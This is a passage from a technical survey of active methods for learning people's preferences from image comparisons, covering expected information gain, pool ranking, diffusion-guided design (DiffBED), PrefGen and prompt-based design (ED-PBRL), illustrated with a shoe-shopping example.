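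The food simulations of Canal and colleagues (2019) are of the second kind. The embedding, which gave each food four numbers, came from real people's judgements of which foods were similar, but the eaters were simulated. The results are averages over 50 runs of 80 answers each. EIG and the two cutting rules beat random pairs by what Canal and colleagues call a "substantial margin", both in locating the person's taste and in ranking 15 foods drawn at random. The paper shows the size of the gain only in charts. All the methods used the same kind of Bayesian update, so the advantage came from the choice of pairs.

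One of the 2024 experiments by Bergström and colleagues is closer to the shopper's case, although its images are chest X-rays. They described each of 200 X-rays with 35 numbers and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers to the patients' ages. The weights served as the true preference vector. A simulated judge then said which of two patients looked older, following the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows the share of all pairs that the program put in the wrong order, averaged over 100 runs, where guessing would give 50%.

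| Rule for choosing pairs | 5 answers | 35 answers | 200 answers | 1,060 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28% | 19% | 12% | 5% |
| EIG (BALD) | 32% | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| GURO | 27% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| BayesGURO | 32% | 17% | 10% | 4% |

With 35 or 200 answers, EIG lowered the error by two percentage points compared with random selection, but the margins of error were three or four points for 35 answers and two points for 200. By 1,060 answers, random selection had the lower error.

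Bergström and colleagues' method, GURO, multiplies p(1 − p) by the standard deviation of the score difference, where p is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first image. When that standard deviation is small, EIG is proportional to p(1 − p) times the square of the standard deviation, so GURO puts more weight on close calls than EIG does. For example, if the program predicts 50:50 for one pair and 90:10 for another, and the second has twice the standard deviation, EIG is higher for the second pair but GURO chooses the first. Bergström and colleagues think that EIG stalled because it avoided close calls. An accurate ranking has to settle those too, even if each one takes several noisy answers.

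EIG's selection rule seems to be the main cause of its stall, rather than the Laplace approximation used to compute it. BayesGURO, which applies nearly the same idea as GURO to samples from the posterior, used the same approximation and didn't stall. A shopper answering fifty questions would finish before the stall, and would care more about the top of the ranking than about the order of the 140th and 141st shoes.

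The crowd-ranking studies are harder to apply to a shopper. ASAP's evaluation doesn't include random selection. In a simulation with 200 images, ASAP reached a set accuracy with a third fewer comparisons than Hybrid-MST (7,065 versus 10,550), which also chooses pairs by expected information gain (EIG). Methods based on EIG estimated the scores more accurately than methods based on sorting, but they were not clearly better at putting the images in the right order.

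Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023) compared active methods with random selection in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*. They replayed crowd judgements of distorted images and videos, and added a synthetic set in which 10% of the answers were wrong. Having 15 people each compare all pairs of 16 versions of a picture would produce 1,800 answers. With a tenth of that number, the scores from the active methods already had a correlation of between 0.86 and 0.97 with the scores from the full data. ASAP, Hybrid-MST and a third active method did better than random selection, but Crowd-BT, also an active method, was not in this leading group. The differences were so small that Mohammadi and Ascenso stretched the correlation scale near 1 to make them visible. With 35% of the answers, most methods reached a correlation close to 1.

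The final version of the paper by Bergström and colleagues includes three tasks with recorded human answers, two of them with images. In one, people had said which of two photographed faces looked older. Each of the 6,072 photographs was described by 75 numbers, and the programs requested up to 50,000 of the recorded answers. When the score depended only on a preference vector, EIG levelled off at a higher error than random selection. In the other image task, people had judged the clarity of 100 distorted images, and the choice of rule made only a modest difference. The programs could only ask about pairs that someone had already judged, which made their choices more similar, so a live test might show larger gaps between the rules.

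More recent work has mostly studied data other than images. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use Fisher information to choose comparisons for training the reward models of language models. They argue that the comparisons should cover the whole embedding space and favour pairs with moderate differences in reward, much as Nadagouda and colleagues recommend moderate distances. For images, the most direct evidence from 2026 comes from the DiffBED experiments, which also test selection from a pool.

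### When random pairs do nearly as well

With few dimensions, random pairs soon give a good enough estimate. Suppose a shopper cares only about heel height, between 0 and 10 cm, and always answers correctly. Each pair then cuts the range at some height. Seven questions that each halve the remaining range would narrow the preferred height to an interval of 0.08 cm, while seven random cuts would leave an interval of 2.2 cm on average. But fifty random cuts would leave only 0.4 cm on average, which is precise enough for a shoe shop.

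More dimensions make it harder to find the right direction by luck. In two dimensions, a randomly chosen direction has a 50% chance of being within 45 degrees of the one in which the posterior is widest. In four dimensions the chance is 18%, and in 64 it is less than one in a billion. At first, though, a uniform prior is equally wide in all directions, so no direction is better than another. With 64 numbers and a sharpness of 10, the first question gives about 0.29 bits if the two images are unrelated and about 0.42 if they are exact opposites, which is the best possible pair. Fifty answers can't narrow all 63 free directions, so a shopper's session may never get far beyond this stage. The benefit of choosing pairs would then come mostly from showing images that differ a lot. It could be larger in a real catalogue, where embeddings crowd together and many random pairs are nearly alike.

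With many answers, the methods converge because the model eventually learns what it can under any sensible rule for choosing pairs. If the program never repeats a pair, every rule also ends up selecting the whole pool. The correlations in the study by Mohammadi and Ascenso show the methods converging at about a third of the full number of answers.

Noisy judges also reduce the gain. If the shopper with the ideal heel sometimes makes mistakes, halving the range no longer works, because one wrong answer would permanently rule out the half containing the ideal. The program has to repeat similar questions, and the error then shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers, as it does with random pairs. Choosing well still lowers the error, but the advantage no longer multiplies with each question. In the running example with a sharpness of 0.2, the best first pair provides 0.014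 bits of information and a random one about 0.009. At those rates, fifty questions would remove roughly 0.7 of the original two bits with the best pairs and 0.5 with random ones, so most of the uncertainty about the shopper would remain either way.

A wrong model causes the most trouble, because the program also uses the model to choose its questions. Suppose people judge age partly by clothes, but the encoder represents only faces. The model then treats the effect of clothes as noise and predicts that answers about the affected pairs would add no information. A program that uses EIG therefore stops asking about those pairs, while random selection still includes them. Bergström and colleagues gave each image its own correction, added to the score from the preference vector, to account for what the encoder had missed. This reduced EIG's disadvantage. But a correction for one photograph doesn't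 help to score a new one, and a shopper's fifty answers would hardly be enough to estimate 1,000 corrections.

Smaller errors in the model may do little harm. In the food simulations, EIG and the cutting rules still outperformed random pairs even when the simulated people's mistakes followed a normal distribution while the program assumed Bradley-Terry.

Some theory also limits what any rule can achieve. Canal and colleagues prove that after i answers, the average squared error of an estimate with d numbers is at least:

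d × 2^(−2i/d) / (2πe)

If the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a box with sides of length 1, halving the typical error takes at least 3 answers in four dimensions and at least 48 in 64 dimensions, even if every question is perfect and the person makes no mistakes. The four-dimensional food simulations, with 80 answers each, therefore had much more room for improvement than a session with a 64-number vector and 50 answers.

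### Where the figure of 80% comes from

Stanford's slides for the elicitation chapter of *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (Truong, Haupt and Koyejo, 2025) claim a much larger gain, stating that well-chosen comparisons "can save 80% of annotation cost". The slides give no citation or experiment to support this claim and don't specify what the saving is relative to.

Elsewhere, the slides report that pretrained image representations cut the number of demonstrations robots needed by a factor of five to ten, or 80% to 90%. Choosing questions played no part in that saving. The 80% in the paper on ASAP refers to computing time.

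An 80% reduction in judgments compared with judging every pair is plausible, since Mohammadi and Ascenso obtained good scores with a tenth of the full set of answers. But random selection also avoids most of the full set, so such a reduction doesn't measure the benefit of choosing pairs carefully.

The X-ray results allow a rough estimate of that benefit. Random selection reached an error of 12% after 200 answers. Interpolating between the columns of the table on a logarithmic scale suggests that EIG would reach the same error after about 120 answers and GURO after about 95, savings of roughly 40% and 50%. To save 80%, a method would have to reach 12% within 40 answers, but GURO's error was still 16% after 35. These estimates use rounded figures from one simulated task, in which the judge answered exactly as the model assumed.

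## Generating realistic and informative images with a diffusion model

A pool limits the program to images that already exist. At the start of the running example, the most informative pairs in the pool give 0.473 bits. If the program could make its own images, it could compare a warm, plain one with a cool, ornate one. Shoppers of all four types would pick their favourite 94% of the time, and the pair would give 0.69 bits.

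The simplest way to make informative images is direct optimisation, which adjusts the pixels step by step to raise EIG. When Saravanan and colleagues used it to search for faces, its designs had higher EIG than DiffBED's, but the images looked like static, so nobody could say which one looked more like a suspect.

This happens because EIG depends on an image only through its embedding. The encoder reduces the 786,432 numbers in a 512 by 512 colour image to 64, so a huge number of different images share any given embedding, and almost all of them look like static. EIG does not favour the few that look like a face or a shoe. The encoder was also trained only on real images, so its embeddings of static have no reliable meaning.

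*Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) describes a related failure. In 1992, Lang and Baum tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits by asking people about images that the learning algorithm had composed. A typical question showed a blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People answered so inconsistently that the attempt failed. Those blurs were still close to real digits, whereas direct optimisation can produce images far from any real one.

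### How overconfidence raises EIG

EIG relies on the choice model's assumptions about how people answer. Saravanan and colleagues compare it with a "true" EIG, calculated from the probabilities with which people really would answer. Nobody knows those probabilities, but the comparison shows where the two values come apart. The true EIG has the same form as the usual one:

true EIG = H_true(answer) − average over v of H_true(answer | v)

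Subtracting this from the formula for EIG and rearranging gives:

EIG = true EIG + average over v of [H_true(answer | v) − H(answer | v)] + [H(answer) − H_true(answer)]

The middle term measures the choice model's overconfidence. It is positive when people with a known taste answer less predictably than the model assumes. The last term is the difference between the modelled and the true predictive entropy.

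Suppose direct optimisation produces two patches of static whose embeddings match those of A and C. The choice model predicts that every shopper will pick their favourite 88% of the time, but real shoppers would choose at random.

| | Choice model | Real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy if the taste were known | 0.527 | 1 |
| Information about the taste | 0.473 | 0 |

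The predictive entropies are equal, so the last term is zero, and the entire 0.473 bits is overconfidence.

Saravanan and colleagues explain why the last term usually doesn't hold the optimiser back, although in principle it could. Because the shopper's taste is uncertain, the program's overall prediction stays near 50:50 even when its prediction for each possible taste is confident. Real answers to a meaningless pair are also near 50:50. The optimiser can therefore increase overconfidence while barely changing the last term.

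The problem gets worse each round because the program treats random answers as evidence. If it follows the first static pair with another whose embeddings match those of A and D, it ends up assigning a 78% probability to a taste selected by chance, the same probability it would assign to a taste after two answers about the real images.

Saravanan and colleagues compare this to reward hacking in reinforcement learning, where a system increases its measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted. Image generators have the same problem. According to *MIRA* (2025), searching for the starting noise that earns the highest reward often produces high-scoring images that are oversaturated or unnatural. In experimental design, the estimated EIG is the measured reward, and the true EIG is what the designers wanted to increase.

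Some researchers respond by making the statistics more robust. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the model's answer probabilities with a loss function, both when updating and when choosing designs. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses designs as if an opponent could distort the model by up to a fixed amount. Saravanan and colleagues keep the choice model but restrict the designs. They argue that no model will be accurate for every arrangement of pixels, and that learning to correct its errors would take far more answers than people will give.

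### Trading information for realism

DiffBED assumes that the choice model is most accurate for images like the ones its encoder learned from. It therefore needs a reference distribution, p_ref, which gives realistic designs a high probability and static a very low one. The value of a design is then:

value = α × EIG(design) + log p_ref(design)

The constant α is the guidance strength. Because log p_ref is very negative for static, the second term penalizes unrealistic images.

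Searching directly for the design with the highest value is difficult for two reasons. Diffusion models can produce samples from p_ref, but they may not give a reliable probability for a particular image. The most probable image is also often unrealistic. For example, if each of the 786,432 numbers in an image came independently from a standard normal distribution, the most probable image would be all zeros, a uniform grey, but typical samples would lie about 887 units away from it and look nothing like it.

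DiffBED therefore draws a random design from a tilted distribution:

p*(design) ∝ p_ref(design) × exp(α × EIG(design))

If α is 10 per bit, a pair with an EIG of 0.473 bits is about 15 times as likely as an equally realistic pair with an EIG of 0.2 bits. A choice between two images gives at most 1 bit of information, so EIG can raise the probability of a pair of static images, relative to an uninformative pair of realistic ones, by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A good p_ref lowers that relative probability by a much larger factor.

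The tilted distribution is also the solution to an optimisation problem. Of all the distributions q from which the program could draw its designs, p* gives the highest value of:

average EIG under q − (1/α) × KL(q ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p_ref and grows as q puts more weight on designs that are rare under p_ref. If α were zero, the program would show random realistic pairs. As α rises, the pairs become more informative but less realistic.

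Realism doesn't remove all overconfidence, though. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, points out that when two images are equally likely under the reference distribution, only the measured reward decides between them. Suppose the encoder is sensitive to lighting but shoppers don't care about it. A pair of realistic shoe images with different lighting could then have a high EIG, and p_ref would not penalize it.

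### Making an image by removing noise

A diffusion model samples from a complicated distribution by running a simple random process whose distribution gradually moves towards the complicated one (Lu, 2026, *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*).

For images, training starts with the reverse of what the model will eventually do. The program mixes each training image x₀ with random noise:

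x_t = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × noise

The number a falls from 1, where the image is clean, to almost 0, where only noise remains. A network learns to predict the noise in x_t. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. DiffBED's sampler also adds some fresh noise along the way. Saravanan and colleagues used 500 steps for handwritten digits, 250 for faces and 100 for shoes.

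At any step, the program can also estimate the finished image by removing all of the predicted noise at once. This is Tweedie's formula:

estimated clean image = (x_t − √(1 − a) × predicted noise) / √a

If the network's prediction is accurate, the estimated clean image is the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t, weighted by how probable each one is given x_t. For example, an image might have a single pixel that is black (−1) or white (1) with equal probability. If a is 0.5 and the noisy value is 0.3, there is a 70% chance that the pixel is white, and the estimated clean value is 0.4, a grey that never occurs in the real images. For the same reason, the estimate for a face is a blurry average early in the process and sharpens as the noise disappears.

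### Steering both images at once

To sample from p* exactly, the program would have to consider every clean image that the current noisy one could become, average exp(α × EIG) over them, and push the noisy image in the direction that raises this average. It would have to finish the image many times over at every step. DiffBED takes a shortcut and calculates EIG for the estimated clean images alone:

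1. Start with two images of pure static.
2. Estimate the clean version of each with Tweedie's formula.
3. Run both estimates through the encoder and calculate the pair's EIG from the particles that represent the posterior.
4. Trace the calculation backwards through the encoder and the diffusion network to find how changes to each noisy image would affect EIG.
5. Take an ordinary denoising step on each image, and add a push in the direction that raises EIG.
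6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the noise is gone, then show the pair.

After the person answers, the program updates the particles and starts again from new static. The diffusion network needs no retraining, because the only thing that changes between rounds is the EIG gradient. (The diffusion model here supplies the designs, whereas Iollo, Heinkelé and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Experimental Design via Contrastive Diffusions*, use one as the prior over the unknown quantity.)

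The reference distribution for a pair is the product of the distributions for its two images. The denoising network therefore treats each image separately, and only EIG connects them. Differentiating the sample formula for EIG shows how. With p_m for the probability that a person with taste m picks the first image A, and p̄ for the average of these probabilities:

gradient of EIG = (β / ln 2) × average over m of [(L_m − L̄) × p_m(1 − p_m) × gradient of s_m(A)]

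L_m is the log-odds ln[p_m / (1 − p_m)], L̄ is the same for p̄, and s_m(A) is the score that taste m gives to A. Tastes that favour A more than the average push A's score up, and those that favour it less push it down. A taste whose answer is almost certain has little influence, because p_m(1 − p_m) is close to zero. For the second image, the pushes are reversed.

At the start of the running example, the gradient pushes A, which is already warm, to be plainer, and C, which is already ornate, to be cooler. If the images follow the gradient, they become the pair worth 0.69 bits. Later, if the program has learned that the shopper likes warm colours but not how much ornament they like, the tastes that remain possible differ mainly in ornament, so the gradient mainly changes ornament.

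Saravanan and colleagues call the shortcut crude but find it guides the images well enough in practice. In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) show how similar shortcuts, which replace the full average with one or a few randomly drawn clean images, can go wrong. In their simplest case, the images follow a normal distribution and the reward falls with squared distance from a target. At a strength where exact tilting would reduce the variance to 33% of its original value, guidance based on one draw reduces it to 14%. Using the average clean image, as DiffBED does, gives the same guidance in this case. Drawing more images improves the result only slowly.

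EIG isn't a squared distance, so the size of the effect on image pairs is unknown. But DiffBED's designs may be less varied and more extreme than samples from p* would be.

The shortcut also makes it hard to move between distant groups of images. In another of Dandapanthula and Boffi's examples, samples fall evenly into two groups, and the reward is constant within each group but higher in one. The gradient therefore gives no direction, and guidance reaches the better group only half the time. Making five samples and keeping the best one succeeds 97% of the time. By analogy, once DiffBED has started to draw a boot, it may not be able to switch to a sandal, even if a sandal would be more informative. It makes only one design per round, so it can't pick the best of several.

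### How hard to push

With too little guidance, DiffBED's pairs are hardly more informative than random ones, and with too much the images fall apart. Saravanan and colleagues therefore adjust the strength at every step:

α at step t = η × |predicted noise| / |EIG gradient|²

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) proposed this rule, a Polyak step size, in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* to make guidance converge faster. The push equals α times the gradient, so its length is η × |predicted noise| / |EIG gradient|. A weaker gradient therefore produces a longer push, which keeps the guidance from fading. But the rule also makes α vary from step to step, so DiffBED doesn't sample from the tilted distribution for any single value of α.

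Saravanan and colleagues chose the remaining constant, η, by eye. They generated a few images at increasing values and kept the highest value that still gave consistently good pictures, which was 0.0375 for faces and 0.10 for shoes.

Shen and colleagues used an image classifier to guide a diffusion model towards pictures of an indigo bird. One attempt failed even though the classifier's error fell to a low level. They blame adversarial gradients, which change pixels in ways that greatly affect a network's output without changing the picture as intended. One remedy they propose is to average the gradient over several randomly altered copies of the estimated image. In DiffBED, adversarial gradients could lead to two realistic faces that look almost the same to a person but have very different embeddings. The pair's EIG would be high, but a real witness would have to guess between them.

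### The experiment with pairs of faces

One of Saravanan and colleagues' experiments involves learning from pairs. Their motivating example is predicting which profiles a user will like on a dating site. They gave each simulated user a hidden preference vector of length 1, with a weight for each of the 23 face attributes. In each of 50 rounds, the user saw two faces and chose one according to the Bradley-Terry model. The faces came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, or from a diffusion model of such faces.

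Besides random selection and direct optimisation, DiffBED had two competitors:

- "Entropy" guided the same diffusion model with predictive entropy instead of EIG.
- "Rank (Pool)" calculated EIG for 1,000 candidate pairs in each round and showed the best one. The candidates were photographs from the diffusion model's own training data.

Saravanan and colleagues measured success by the average cosine similarity between the true vector and samples from the posterior. DiffBED beat random selection and direct optimisation by a wide margin, and also beat Entropy. But picking the best of 1,000 pairs did slightly better than DiffBED.

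Direct optimisation failed here for a different reason than in the face search. Its designs had only about as much EIG as random pairs. Saravanan and colleagues suspect that the classifier that estimates the attributes is the cause. Such a network tends to give a probability near 0 or 1 that a face has glasses, so small changes to the pixels barely affect its output. If a classifier calculates a probability c with the usual S-shaped curve, the slope is c(1 − c), which is about 250 times smaller at 99.9% than at 50%. Near the boundary between "glasses" and "no glasses", the gradient can change abruptly. So DiffBED's large lead over direct optimisation in this experiment isn't evidence about overconfidence.

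The paper gives the same explanation for the pool's success. DiffBED also needs the gradient of EIG, while ranking needs only its value. The diffusion model at least keeps the images in a region where informative pairs exist, so poor gradients affect DiffBED less than they affect direct optimisation. Ranking suits attributes that are either present or absent, because a random sample of photographs already contains many clear examples of both.

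### Four images at a time, and single shoes

Saravanan and colleagues' other image experiments used four-image rankings and single-shoe ratings instead of pairs. The simulated witness looked for either a CelebA face or a handwritten digit from MNIST, whose embeddings had 32 numbers instead of 64. The shoe images came from a version of Stable Diffusion v1.5, a general image generator, that was adapted to Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs.

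| Experiment | Images per round | Answer | Runs | DiffBED compared with the best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face preferences | 2 | Pick one | 10 | Slightly worse |
| Digit search | 4 | Rank the best two | 25 | Better |
| Face search | 4 | Rank the best two | 10 | Better |
| Shoe search | 1 | Rate from 1 to 5 | 10 | Marginally worse |

DiffBED beat random selection in all four tests. Judging by the paper's curves, the leading methods finished at a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for digits and about 0.6 for faces and shoes. Direct optimisation stayed near zero in both four-image searches and learned nothing useful about shoes either. The shoe results improved slightly with ratings from 1 to 10 instead of 1 to 5.

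In the face search, DiffBED began with sets of faces that differed in broad features such as gender and hair colour, then moved on to finer details. Guidance by predictive entropy doesn't encourage such differences, because four nearly identical faces have the highest predictive entropy, as do an image and its copy.

Whether DiffBED beats the pool seems to depend on the number of images per round. In a good set of four, all the images differ from one another in useful ways. This rarely happens by chance, but DiffBED adjusts all four together. Saravanan and colleagues expect its advantage to grow with the size of the set, which would make pairs one of the less favourable cases. A shop that already has a catalogue can therefore probably do as well with ranking, which is simpler and shows shoes that the customer can buy.

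### What the simulated answers assume

All of these experiments used simulated answers instead of real people's, so they needed a rule for how people respond to static. The comparison with direct optimisation depends on that rule. For the digits, a separate network identified images that didn't look like digits. The simulated witness never ranked those images in the top two if there were enough realistic digits to choose from, and it ranked the images at random when all four failed the check.

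In the face search, direct optimisation got close to the target when the witness answered exactly as the choice model assumed. Its usual failure therefore follows from the assumption that people can't give useful answers about static. That assumption is surely right, but because the near-zero results depend on it, they demonstrate the problem without measuring how real people would respond to partly degraded images.

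Both methods show realistic images, so this rule doesn't affect the lead over random selection, but the encoder does. For realistic images, the simulated witness ranks faces with the same encoder and formula that the program uses to interpret the ranking. If guidance made a change that the encoder detects but a person can't see, the simulated witness would respond to it reliably, and DiffBED would get credit for information that no real witness could provide. Random selection wouldn't get this advantage, because its photographs aren't changed to influence the encoder, so the lead could be smaller in tests with people.

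### When more candidates make the result worse

Generating designs may have one advantage over ranking them, but only when the model is wrong for some candidates. Saravanan and colleagues show this with a problem that involves no images. A program must locate two hidden signal sources on a flat map using 30 sensor readings. Its model of the signal is correct inside eight circles of radius 0.4, but outside them the sources are half as strong as in the model. The reference distribution consists of eight normal distributions, one centred on each circle, each with a standard deviation of 0.1.

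Direct optimisation often placed the sensor outside the circles and located the sources less accurately than random draws from the reference distribution. DiffBED was the most accurate. Picking the best of 1,000 candidates gave a larger error than picking the best of five, although both sets came from the reference distribution.

A random candidate from this distribution has less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of falling outside all the circles. With five candidates per round, this probably won't happen even once in 30 rounds. With 1,000, the chance is roughly a quarter in each round, so it will almost certainly happen during the run. Random selection rarely shows such an outlier, but the program ranks candidates by EIG without checking how unusual they are, so it picks the outlier whenever its EIG is the highest.

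Larger pools also make the winner's curse worse. The candidate with the highest estimated EIG is often one whose EIG was overestimated. Suppose all the candidates are equally good and the estimates have a typical error of 0.02 bits. The highest-rated of five will then appear about 0.02 bits better than it is, and the highest-rated of 1,000 about 0.06 bits better. Better estimates solve this problem, and for image pairs, averaging over a million particles reduces the random error to less than 0.001 bits. But more particles can't correct a wrong choice model, so the problem of outliers would remain.

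Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, found that choosing examples with BALD, the form of EIG from Houlsby and colleagues, led to worse predictions as the pool of examples grew. Larger pools contained more obscure examples, and BALD tended to select them because it scores examples by how much they would reveal about the model, even if that information is irrelevant to the cases that matter. They propose measuring the expected information about predictions for a chosen set of cases instead. A shop could use its own catalogue as that set. The gain may be smaller for a preference vector than for a flexible model because, as they note, learning about a linear model's parameters usually improves its predictions everywhere.

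In the face search, Saravanan and colleagues tried pools of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidate sets, and the estimates improved with each increase. All the candidates were real photographs, and the simulated witness answered questions about them just as the choice model predicted. A larger pool therefore improved the chance of finding an informative set without adding outliers. A shop's catalogue might fall in between. If it includes badly lit photographs or pictures of shoe boxes, a large pool would give the program more chances to choose them.

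### Matching the computing time

DiffBED does much more work per design than a program that only generates images, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount of compute. Saravanan and colleagues measure this by counting passes through the networks. At each denoising step, DiffBED runs the diffusion network and the encoder forwards once, then traces the EIG calculation backwards through both. They assume a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, and put the total at four passes per step. They conclude that a program could generate and rank about four unguided designs in the time DiffBED takes to make one. They give this baseline, "Rank (Diffuse)", five designs to be generous.

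Their assumptions actually add up to six passes per step, because there are two forward passes and two backward passes that count double, so the fair number of designs would be about six. But they count the encoder as equal to the diffusion network, although it takes much less compute. If the encoder took no compute, the total would be three. Five is therefore a reasonable allowance, and DiffBED did better than this baseline in all three image searches. The pair experiment didn't include the baseline.

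Rank (Pool), with 1,000 candidates, also took roughly as long to run as DiffBED. This comparison could understate how well a pool works when the images are fixed. If a shop had already stored the embeddings of its catalogue, the program could rank far more than 1,000 pairs in the same time. DiffBED has the advantage when no pool exists and the program has to generate every candidate. Saravanan and colleagues point out that generating 10,000 candidates would take significantly longer than running DiffBED once.

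## Searching attributes, prompts and latent codes instead of pixels

DiffBED searches all possible arrangements of pixels and relies on a diffusion model to keep its images realistic. Keeping images realistic is easier in a smaller space, where a generator can turn every point into a plausible image. Brochu's sphere gallery searched such a space, defined by a few material parameters. With modern generators, a point can be a set of attribute levels, a prompt or a latent code (a group of settings inside the generator).

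A smaller space also needs fewer answers. Narrowing each number that describes a taste to a tenth of its range takes about 3.3 bits. Two attributes therefore need about 7 bits, four need 13, and a 64-number vector needs 213, far more than fifty pairs can provide. But the program can only learn preferences that the space can express.

### Attributes

*PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) lets a user edit a generated face by choosing one face from each pair shown, which suits qualities such as anger that are hard to put a number on. The system uses StyleGAN2, which generates a face from a list of numbers called a latent code. Another network adjusts this code to change the face's age or the direction it is looking, and is designed to keep the person recognisable.

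Both images in a question are edits of the same face, so they differ mainly in the attributes the question is about. Two photographs from a pool would also differ in lighting, hair and expression, any of which could affect the answer.

PrefGen represents a person's taste as an ideal point, such as a certain age and a certain angle of the head. It starts from a uniform prior and updates it by Markov chain sampling. Its first rule for choosing questions, taken from Canal and colleagues, favours pairs that cut the space near the posterior mean. PrefGen applies this rule to many random pairs.

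This rule gets worse as the session goes on. Once the posterior has shrunk to a small patch, few random pairs have a boundary that passes through it. But a generator isn't limited to a list of candidates, so Helbling and colleagues also calculate a pair directly:

first image = m + r u, second image = m − r u

Here m is the posterior mean, u is the direction in which the posterior is widest, and r is the distance of each image from the mean. The boundary passes through m at right angles to u for any value of r. Changing r affects only how reliably a person can answer, which this rule does not account for. Info-Synth, the 2026 method of Nadagouda and colleagues, uses the same kind of pair but also calculates the best r.

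Helbling and colleagues tested the rules on 20 simulated users, each with a random target for age and for how far the head turns left or right. The users answered 30 questions and always picked the face closer to their target. The comparison included an LSTM, a neural network that learns to predict the target directly from a series of answers. The table shows the share of all possible settings that were closer to the target than the final estimate.

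| Method | Settings closer than the estimate |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 13.3% |
| Random pairs | 5.7% |
| Best of many random pairs | 0.15% |
| Calculated pairs | 0.003% |

The paper ranks random pairs below the LSTM by squared error, reporting 0.189 for random pairs and 0.059 for the LSTM. The 0.189 is probably a misprint for 0.0189. Always guessing the middle of the space would give an error of at most 0.167, and an estimate that beats 94% of all settings must have a much smaller error than that.

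Calculated pairs do so well here because there are only two numbers to learn and the users never make mistakes, so each answer can rule out about half of the remaining possibilities. But nobody could see the difference in a face between the results from calculated pairs and those from the best of many random pairs. If the age scale covered 60 years, the shares in the table would correspond to errors of two months for calculated pairs, just over one year for the best of many random pairs, and roughly eight years for random pairs.

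The pattern was the same with four attributes. When the simulated users made errors, accuracy declined gradually. But Helbling and colleagues adjusted the sharpness to each level of noise, so the program always had a roughly correct estimate of how unreliable its user was. No real people took part in the experiments.

PrefGen first estimates the user's ideal point and then generates an image from it. Because the attributes are named, the user can read and correct the estimate, but someone has to choose the attributes beforehand. If a witness remembers a scar but the system only adjusts age and pose, it can't add the scar no matter how many questions the witness answers.

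Helbling and colleagues partly solve this with CLIP. To add anger as an attribute, they subtract the embedding of "a person with a neutral expression" from that of "a person with an angry expression", then adjust the latent code until the face's embedding has moved the desired distance in that direction. This allows any attribute the user can name, although the researchers caution that distance along a straight line in CLIP's space may not match how strong an attribute looks to people.

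### Prompts

A prompt can describe many more things than a short list of attributes can. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2025) presents ED-PBRL, which learns a person's taste by building prompts from a vocabulary of about 5,000 words and phrases. Each prompt has six parts: a subject such as "man sitting", then mood, style, composition, lighting and detail.

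The program builds four prompts at a time. After adding each part, it uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to turn the four unfinished prompts into images, and the user picks one. The user therefore gives six answers for each complete set of four prompts, which Schacht and colleagues call an episode.

The preference vector holds 768 weights, and a prompt's score is the sum of the numbers in its CLIP text embedding, each multiplied by its weight. The choice model extends Bradley-Terry to four options, so the probability of picking an option is its exp(score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all four. ED-PBRL finds the single vector that best fits the answers, with a penalty on long vectors, instead of keeping a posterior. The regularisation strength, λ, sets the size of this penalty.

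**The objective.** ED-PBRL chooses prompts by Fisher information. With xᵢ for the embedding of option i and pᵢ for the probability that the user picks it, one question provides:

Fisher information = Σ pᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ − (Σ pᵢxᵢ)(Σ pᵢxᵢ)ᵀ

This is the covariance matrix of the options' embeddings, with each option weighted by its chance of being picked. With two options, the formula reduces to the p(1 − p) rule for pairs.

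The program adds up these matrices over all questions, adds λ to the diagonal, and looks for the prompts that minimise:

trace(V × total information⁻¹)

This is V-optimality. Schacht and colleagues build V from the differences between words in the same category, so the program focuses on learning preferences such as which of two lighting words the user prefers, instead of treating every direction in the embedding space as equally important.

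**Equal probabilities.** The probabilities pᵢ depend on the user's taste, which is unknown at the start. ED-PBRL replaces each with 1/K, where K is the number of options. For pairs, this is exactly the average probability under a normal prior centred on zero, because every preference vector has an equally likely opposite that swaps the two probabilities.

With more options, it is only an approximation. Suppose the program shows shoes with heels of 0, 5 and 10 cm, and the score is a weighted sum. People usually choose the 10 cm heel if they like high heels and the 0 cm heel if they dislike them. The 5 cm heel never has the highest score, so people choose it less than a third of the time.

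Even for pairs, the step gives the exact average probability but not the exact average information. p(1 − p) reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 1/2, but in the running example its average over the four tastes is only 0.134 for A against B and 0.105 for A against C. The approximation therefore overstates the information and doesn't distinguish easy choices from difficult ones. It simply favours options whose embeddings are far apart.

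In return, the program can choose all its questions before the user answers any of them. The calculation takes about ten minutes on one A100 graphics processor and doesn't depend on the user, so a company could run it once and use the same questions for everyone. Schacht and colleagues also describe an adaptive version that recalculates after each batch of answers, but their tests use the fixed one.

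**The convex form.** If the 5,000 entries were divided evenly among the six categories, they would make more than 10¹⁷ prompts. The program can't search every set of four prompts, so it optimises the probability of choosing each word at each step. Each of the four prompts has its own set of these probabilities, called a policy, so there are about 20,000 numbers to adjust.

Write d(w) for the probability of word w at a given step, averaged over the four policies. The information from that step is then:

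Σ d(w) x_w x_wᵀ − m mᵀ, where m = Σ d(w) x_w

This is the spread of the embeddings when the program draws words from the average policy. Schacht and colleagues prove that the objective is concave, meaning that a mixture of two designs always scores at least as high as the average of their scores. The search therefore can't get stuck on a design that is only better than its neighbours.

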